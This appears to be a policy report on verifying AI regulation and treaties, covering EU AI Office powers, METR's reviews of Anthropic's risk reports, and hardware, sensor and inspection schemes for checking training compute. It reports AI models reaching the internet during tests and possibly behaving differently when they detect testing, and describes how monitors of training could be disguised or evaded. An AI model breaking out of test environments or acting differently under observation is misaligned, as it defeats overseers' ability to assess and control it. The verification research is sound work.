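| Staff and logs | To carry out the safety tests described | To report training that is missing from the logs |
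| Physical premises | To protect the building and equipment | To follow copyright law when choosing training data |

Published documents contain what the company chooses to release. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close to a factor of two the company thought it was.

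Written answers can be incomplete even when the company is honest. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and that staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. If the AI Office had asked in July how many incidents there had been, Anthropic would have given an honest but incorrect answer.

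Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those because there were too many for people to read. The company found no other incidents as serious. A regulator that demanded the same records would need a similar tool, and might rely on a model made by the company it was investigating.

A regulator can test a model's behavior directly through an interface. If the model gives a forbidden answer to a share f of dangerous requests, n random tests will produce at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that f is below one in a thousand. The same confidence that f is below one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure. Both figures hold only for requests like those in the tests, and an attacker looks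 for unusual ones.

As with states, it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In June METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used an API to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) concluded that it would need harder tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that this detection is more common than the company believes.

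A tester also sees only the version of a service that the interface reaches. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This became known because Anthropic disclosed it, and someone testing the public product could not have discovered it.

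With the weights, a regulator can count them, examine the model's design and test the model without its filters. But it cannot read the training compute off the file. For a model that uses all its weights at every step, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processed in training. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the Act's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would have taken 1.2 × 10^25, just over. The file is the same size in both cases, and only the training records show which number is right.

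Logs and interviews can fill that gap. An investigator can compare the declared number of tokens with the time the chips spent working, and can ask the engineers why a test result is missing. The comparison still depends on having all the logs. Inspectors who visit the premises can check doors, guards and network connections, which helps verify the duty to protect the model, but they cannot tell what data the machines are processing by looking at them. Officials from Brussels would also need permission from the host country, as American export control officers do in China.

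### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic with different levels of access during 2026. By the start of September it had spent ten business days testing Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, but its preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from the company. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff (METR, 2026). An AI Office inquiry that combined Article 91 questions with an Article 92 evaluation might start with similar evidence.

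In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which the public could not read in full, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither.

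Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were too limited for even a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe easily. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so the July conclusion does not automatically apply to later models.

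The internal report also contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But a regulator with only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly.

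Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Fast automated research could produce dangerous models before anyone had time to test them.

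The extra access led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained unsure how to read it even with the extra access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other readers have to rely on METR for much of the argument.

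A regulator with less access and no cooperation should expect to learn less than METR did about whether a model is safe. The regulator may not know which documents to ask for, and a reluctant company can answer narrowly or contest each request. The AI Office also has few people, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit sent six people to each developer, as METR did at Anthropic, it could cover six of the more than 30 companies the office has questioned.

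The AI Office has some advantages over METR. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the company has no veto over its findings. It can also question companies that would never invite an evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had agreed to take part. The AI Office also has new channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and confidential tips from people who work with providers. A tip from an engineer might have exposed the missing filters months earlier.

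The AI Office also has an easier question to answer than METR did. Article 55 requires a provider to test a model and to assess and reduce its risks, and an investigator with the records can establish whether the provider ran the tests and acted on the results. It is harder to establish whether the remaining risk is low, which is a scientific judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. If Cotra is right, even a regulator with complete access could confirm that a company had followed its procedure without knowing whether the procedure was good enough.

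### Where the Act stops

Most of the Act's duties apply only if a provider places a model on the European market, but a developer abroad can use a model for its own research without offering it to anyone. Anthropic has disclosed one such model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Other companies may have similar undisclosed models. Internal models can be among the most capable and may have wide access to the company's computers.

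The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The hacking incidents all happened during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the planned investigations who believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could argue this from its guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a provider that intends to sell a model should already be managing its risks. This argument does not apply to a model that nobody intends to sell.

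Training usually takes place outside the EU, often in data centres that the developer rents. The AI Office can ask the developer for its training records but cannot order the operator of a data centre in Texas to produce its copy. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the details it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, yet that information determines whether a model meets the 10^25 threshold. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. Equipment that records what chips compute might eventually help, but Articles 91 to 93 do not entitle the AI Office to install it.

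AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act. A provider that also sells its commercial model to an army still has its ordinary duties for that model, but the AI Office cannot see the version that the army has adapted on a classified network. This may be the most serious gap for a treaty between rival powers, because each would worry most about the other's military projects.

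A provider may also refuse to cooperate. The Commission can fine it, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no assets in Europe, because courts in other countries do not generally enforce foreign fines. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million under European data protection law. The company replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A home government may also prevent a provider from cooperating. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and the Chinese government could apply it to a request from the Commission.

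If a provider leaves the European market, the AI Office loses its leverage over the provider's next model. The office may not even be able to remove the previous model, since a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### What European customers are worth

The threat of losing customers can still lead a foreign developer to change its product, if it wants to keep those customers enough. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Within a month OpenAI added the privacy notices and age checks the authority wanted and restored the service. When the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a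 block but did not get the information it had asked for.

The deterrence condition p > G / (G + L) shows why losing access to the market deters a large company more than the fine does. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €100 billion could gain €5 billion by hiding a failed safety test. The maximum fine is €3 billion, so the fine alone deters the provider only if the chance of detection exceeds 5 / (5 + 3), or about 63%. If the provider would also lose €10 billion in profits by losing access to the European market, the required chance falls to 5 / (5 + 13), or about 28%. These figures are invented, but the largest American developers earn substantial revenue in Europe.

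The threat to remove a model from the EU market is less credible than the formula suggests, because removal would also hurt European companies that have built the model into their products. Developers know this and may expect the Commission to stop at a fine. The Commission can reduce the problem by restricting only the newest version of a model, which fewer customers depend on.

Market power works best for duties where the evidence is already in Europe or the provider can easily show that it has complied. A single regulator can check without help that a provider has published a summary of its training data, appointed a representative and given customers the required information, and that a released model's safeguards keep working in repeated tests. If the provider supplies records to stay in the market, the regulator can also check much of its testing. One regulator can therefore verify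 foreign developers' compliance with a substantial part of the Act.

The EU AI Act helps other governments verify compliance much less than it helps the EU. The AI Office must protect the trade secrets it receives, so the US or Chinese government would normally see its conclusion without the underlying evidence. However, the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Two regulators could then compare the answers a provider gave each of them and look for contradictions, which neither could do alone.

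## Checking computations inside a data centre

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for its training records, but it cannot install equipment to check whether those records are complete. If two states agreed to check each other, each could attach sensors to the other's machines, demand records that the operator cannot secretly alter, and test unreleased models in a building that both sides guard. Engineers tried several of these tools in 2026, but nobody has yet combined them into a system that rival states could rely on.

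Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until it has passed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer will not give a rival state the model's weights, which are its most valuable secret, and the rival will not reveal its test questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass the test.

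### Four things to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verification of such a rule into four tasks.

| Task | Under the weapons-test rule | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared computations happened as declared | The developer submits the model it really trained and will release | Correctness |
| Confirm that they comply with the rule | The model passes the test | Compliance |
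| Account for all large computations in known data centres | No known data centre trains or runs an untested model | Completeness |
| Rule out hidden data centres | No secret site does so either | Completeness |

A state that wants to cheat will do so in the way the Verifier is least able to detect. If the Verifier would detect 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, its chance of catching a careful violator is about 40%, and better checks on declarations will not raise it. Equipment inside known data centres does little to reveal hidden ones, so the Verifier still needs satellites, chip records and inspections to find them.

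The study covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as the work that thousands of advanced chips can do over several months. Training a new frontier model counts, but running a finished model for a handful of users does not. A state could therefore break the weapons-test rule on a small scale, using too little compute for most of these methods to detect.

### Six layers of evidence

The study proposes six sources of evidence, which it calls layers. Each could in principle help with all four tasks, so if one fails, another can make up for it.

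| Layer | What it measures | Whose cooperation it needs | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Which code, data and model a chip used | Chip makers and the data centre operator | On sale, but not proven against attacks by states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the building | The operator, and network equipment makers for the fullest version | Designs |
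| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | The operator | Tests on single chips, and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Staff, their employer and the host government | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | What staff reveal when questioned | The same | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | None from the checked state | In use |

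On-chip features give the most direct evidence of a computation, because the chip itself records what it did. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, identifying the code and data used and the model produced. Confidential computing keeps data in encrypted memory while the chip processes them, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. It also lets outsiders confirm which program is running.

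Outsiders can trust a chip's report of what software it is running only if they trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer puts secret keys into each chip, the chip uses them to sign a description of its software, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature. If the manufacturer leaks the keys or secretly works with the data centre's operator, a valid signature doesn't show that the description is true. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not helped the US government, and the United States would have to believe that Huawei had not helped the Chinese government.

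Existing chips also have a poor security record. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Updates can fix some flaws but not those in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

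Few AI users can ask for this kind of proof today. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Nvidia documents confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four AI vendors examined offers the feature through its ordinary interface.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. With taps between the chips, a Verifier could compare the numbers the chips exchange with those the declared job should produce. But some of the equipment that carries this traffic is in the same package as the AI chip, so tapping all of it would require manufacturers to redesign their products. Far fewer cables cross the boundary of the data centre.

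*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device for that boundary. The device calculates a short fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the Verifier, while the operator stores the traffic itself. Months later, the Verifier can choose any fingerprint and demand that a secure facility check the corresponding traffic. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record.

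The device should make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but does not stop the training. An operator that wanted only a short answer from a secret computation would be harder to catch than one that wanted the whole model. An operator could also hide information in a model's ordinary replies to customers, because the same question can have many acceptable answers. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

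Engineers could close most of that gap if the Verifier could repeat a computation and get exactly the same reply, because it could then detect any alteration. Small rounding differences between runs have made this difficult. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that removes these differences in a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed, so exact repetition now looks practical outside the laboratory.

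Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between chips instead of reading the data they carry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the wiring and leave cameras behind but would not need to see any code.

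### Sensors on the power supply

The Verifier uses analog sensors, which measure physical signs such as electric current and heat, to detect undeclared work. The operator declares every large job, and trusted chips elsewhere repeat randomly chosen parts of each one to confirm that it gives the claimed result. The sensors show roughly how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared jobs account for much less than that, the machines did other work too.

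Small errors in this bookkeeping can hide a lot of computing. If the Verifier can account for the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, the operator has the equivalent of 5,000 chips to use unobserved. At 40% utilisation, they could perform

5,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

in a year, which is enough to break the weapons-test rule. The repetition of declared jobs is not ready either: *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes proofs of how a model was trained as still needing research and development.

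Researchers have made more progress in using sensors to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught only 48–88% at first, but at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. An operator might evade detection more often with an unanticipated disguise, though the four they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

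One answer is to have a monitor learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 sessions of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

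The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work during the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that time, the monitor may classify training as permitted and fail to flag it later. The Verifier can test the monitor with training it has arranged, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

Using a single power meter for a whole facility would take much less equipment. The meter could look for the rhythm of training steps, about one a second, as Parshall did on local power lines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, and it gave false alarms in 1% of recordings of inference.

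The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of those short recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator using the disguise needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

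For the weapons-test rule, power sensors could help reveal undeclared training, but not the release of an untested model. Serving such a model to customers is ordinary inference, and power readings do not show which model is running or whether anyone has tested it.

### Staff, interviews and spies

Training a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's paper on Llama 3 named 529, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. A whistleblower programme would let employees see what their employer had declared and report anything false. If every employee regularly met the inspectors in private, the employer could not tell from the meetings who had reported something. Anonymous reports and financial rewards could also help.

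Interviews may expose what people meant to hide, because a group that has agreed on a false story has to tell it consistently, and inspectors can compare the answers. The two sides would agree on a list of permitted questions to protect other secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whether better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but does not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

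National intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without permission. States with weak intelligence services might rely on those with strong ones, trusting that the United States and China each have every reason to catch the other in a violation. But as the INF dispute showed, a state may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its sources.

All three methods lose much of their value if a government gives the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI may make this easier by taking over work that once needed hundreds of engineers, although people would probably still build the data centres and make the main decisions. The team might still need outside help to defeat the technical layers. At most chip factories, for instance, a secret design change would have to get past several people who approve such changes.

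### What several layers add

If three independent layers each detect half of all violations, the chance that a violation escapes all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Together they detect

1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 87.5%.

The result is lower if the layers share a weakness. In a share s of cases, the violator might have a way around all three at once, perhaps because one compromised company made the equipment for all of them. If each layer still detects half of all violations, it must detect 0.5 / (1 − s) of those in the remaining cases, and the combined figure is

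(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.5 / (1 − s))^3].

| Share of violations that evade all layers through a common weakness | Detected by each layer | Detected by all three together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 76% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last case, the second and third layers add nothing. By the condition p > G / (G + L), detecting 87.5% of violations deters a state whose gain from undetected cheating is up to seven times its loss if caught. Detecting 76% deters a state only if the gain is no more than about three times the loss.

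A Verifier should prefer verification layers that fail for different reasons. Whistleblowers and interviews may both fail if staff are loyal, so adding interviews to a whistleblower programme may help less than adding a power meter. Confidential computing and a network tap are a stronger pair if different companies make the equipment than if both depend on one supplier.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent layers raises a false alarm in 10% of innocent cases, 27% of innocent cases will trigger at least one. Acting only when at least two layers raise an alarm would cut false alarms to 2.8%, but it would also cut detection from 87.5% to 50%. The parties might do better to ask questions after one alarm and demand an inspection after a second.

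### Testing a secret model in a neutral data centre

The monitoring described so far does not show whether the model passes the weapons test. To check this, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard, and that would run calculations on data neither side could see. Under the weapons-test rule, it could work as follows.

1. **Inspection.** Both sides examine the developer's data centre and the neutral one, then keep the machines under continuous monitoring so that nobody can replace or alter them unnoticed.
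2. **Commitment.** As the developer trains the model, its machines produce cryptographic commitments to the data, the code and the finished weights. The other state receives only these short strings.
3. **Submission.** The developer sends the weights and training records, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Machines there calculate the commitments again and compare them with those that the other state already holds.
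4. **Reconstruction.** The machines repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the declared data and code really produce these weights, and that the declared number of FLOP is right.
5. **Testing.** The other state submits its secret questions. A program that both sides have reviewed puts them to the model and marks the answers.
6. **Result.** Both sides learn whether the model passed. The data centre then erases the weights, the questions and the answers.
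7. **Release.** The servers that run the model for customers produce commitments too, which show whether it is the one that passed.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer's machine combines the data m with a random number r and calculates

c = H(m, r),

where H is a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any size into a string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can work out m from c or find different data that give the same c. A string of 256 bits is enough for a model of any size. If the developer later submits a weaker model to the test, its commitment will not match.

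The final step, which matters as much as the test, is to confirm that the tested model is the one in training or deployment. Otherwise a developer could have one model tested and release another. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, stresses this requirement.

A dishonest Verifier could also use the tests to steal the model, by writing questions whose answers reveal the weights piece by piece. The simplest protection is to limit how much information each test releases. A pass-or-fail result contains one bit, so a thousand tests could release at most a thousand bits, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion.

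A single bit may not be enough when the result is unclear. A human expert might need to read the answers and ask follow-up questions, but would then leave with information about the model. The parties could keep the expert isolated or limit how much each answer may reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests using an AI system as the examiner, because the parties could erase its memory afterwards. They would first have to agree that it was competent and that neither had tampered with it.

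Harack and colleagues describe producing the commitments with either the confidential computing features of existing AI chips or new network devices like the one at the data centre boundary. A state could use both methods at once, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's chips would not undermine the whole scheme. Both methods would still depend on the neutral data centre, which would remain a shared weakness.

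### Equipment that neither side can supply alone

Whoever supplies the monitoring equipment could use it to cheat. American taps in a Chinese data centre might copy trade secrets or contain a hidden switch that shuts the machines down. Chinese taps might send fingerprints of a permitted job while the machines did something else. Both the Prover and the Verifier must therefore be able to trust the equipment.

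The two sides could start by agreeing on and publishing one simple design. They could watch the factory make the devices, then choose some at random and take them apart. If 1% of the devices contained a hidden change, dismantling 300 randomly chosen devices would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single altered device in an important place, so inspectors would also need to scan the remaining devices without damaging them.

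This would be far easier for a power meter or a network tap than for an AI chip. Two states could produce such simple devices together on older equipment, without the most advanced factories. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the ways to check a chip from design to production, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several.

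*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device designed to avoid the problem by using no processor that both sides have to trust. A passive splitter, a simple optical part with no electronics, divides the light in a fibre into two identical signals. One copy of the fingerprints goes to the Verifier and the other to the Prover, who can confirm that they are correct and nothing else is leaving. The Verifier can watch the Prover's part of the device in the same way.

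The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could hold hidden messages. Whoever chose those numbers could hide messages in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each picks a bit, 0 or 1, and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal their bits, and the device uses 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the outcome.

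The neutral data centre could divide control in a similar way. The Verifier would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust their results. The Prover would control the outer room, block radio signals, watch the cables and search people as they left, so it could trust that its secrets stayed inside. In an agreement between equals, the two sides would swap roles to test the Verifier's model.

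To repeat a Chinese developer's training exactly, the American side might need the same kind of Chinese chip, which it does not trust. It could imitate that chip on its own hardware, but an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times. If it accepted results that matched only approximately, it could instead ask the developer to convert the code for American chips.

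Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this trust. They let one party show that it has carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares them with confidential computing, which is fast but requires trust in the chip maker, and with having several providers repeat the work, which requires at least one of them to be honest. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both requirements, but they still take so much computation that the paper treats this as the main problem to solve.

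### Whether five years is realistic

Harack and colleagues made their estimate of about five years of serious effort in July 2025. They thought engineers might design, build and install some network devices within months, but that new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's data centres. They expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years, so a rule on commercial models would be much easier to check than one on armed drones.

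*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this estimate. It describes the closest thing yet to the neutral data centre, a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100 with confidential computing. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, supplied secret questions about chemical and biological weapons and other dangers from a collection maintained by the industry group MLCommons. Google's staff did not see the questions, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

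The demonstration Harack cited, by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of test data. Moving from that test to a company's proprietary model took two years. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than the hardware did.

The 2026 test was still much easier than one between rival states would be. Google supplied the model, the cloud service and the service that verified the machine's signature, so AVERI had to trust the company it was evaluating. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that ran the model, because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. An American company might persuade an American institute on those terms, but would be much less likely to persuade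 the Chinese government.

The model also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many working together. The researchers name secure clusters as their next step. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and marked them, so they learned much more than whether it had passed. The test did not link the model to a record of its training or to the version customers use, so it covered the fifth of the seven steps but not the steps that would stop a developer from submitting a different model.

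Security is the greater uncertainty. None of the experiments with enclaves or sensors tested the equipment against the best engineers a state could employ. Harack doubts that existing chips would withstand them, and MIRI's *Summary* expresses the same doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that violators will find ways around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Even if the system could be built in five years, a defence ministry might still not be convinced that its rival cannot break it.

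It is also unclear whether the five years have started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that most of the research problems it lists were receiving little or no work in early 2025. It identifies $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and projects another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working prototypes later. The 2026 experiments make the engineering look more feasible, but a few million dollars and a handful of small teams fall short of the serious effort the estimate assumes.

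States that wanted a rule sooner could make up for immature technology by granting inspectors more access. MIRI believes inspectors could begin counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. The weapons test could go ahead without a neutral data centre if the developer let foreign inspectors sit beside its engineers and watch. The inspectors would then see the model's answers and perhaps some of the code, and the developer would see the inspectors' questions.

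## A draft treaty with its own inspectorate

The most detailed plan for giving foreign inspectors continuous access is a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The paper defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would bring most AI chips into data centres open to inspectors. But the United States and China could each veto any surprise inspection, including one on their own territory.

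Scher and colleagues see little value in one country halting alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty.

### Limits on training and the duty to register chips

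The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit FLOP instead. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

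Governments would have to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit would make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips is over the limit.

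The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need

10^24 / (16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400) ≈ 731 days

to reach 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with fewer chips would need more than two years for a forbidden run.

Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

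Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, authorities would find each cluster by about the time it could first finish a forbidden run. This schedule conflicts with Article V of the same draft, which gives governments 120 days to locate and move every covered cluster. For the smallest clusters, two years is more believable than 120 days because satellites cannot find them.

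Article VII provides for continuous checks on how chips in declared facilities are used, with inspectors, cameras, power meters and the other equipment described above. If those checks cannot rule out forbidden work, even if only because the technology is immature, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors then confirm that they stay off. Military and intelligence facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

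### Who governs and who inspects

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could admit other members and would make every decision by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use, oversee restricted research and collect intelligence. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years and could overrule the body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

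The inspectors who approve training runs would represent the United States and China, not the technical body. Both the accused state and the state requesting a surprise visit, known as a challenge inspection, would have to accept the inspection team.

An earlier and more centralised version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so the council could have sent inspectors to China or the United States against that country's wishes. The later version drops that power, probably because neither country would sign otherwise. More generally, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the choice of inspectors affects both a treaty's political chances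 and its security risks, but countries that do not trust one another still need good grounds for confidence.

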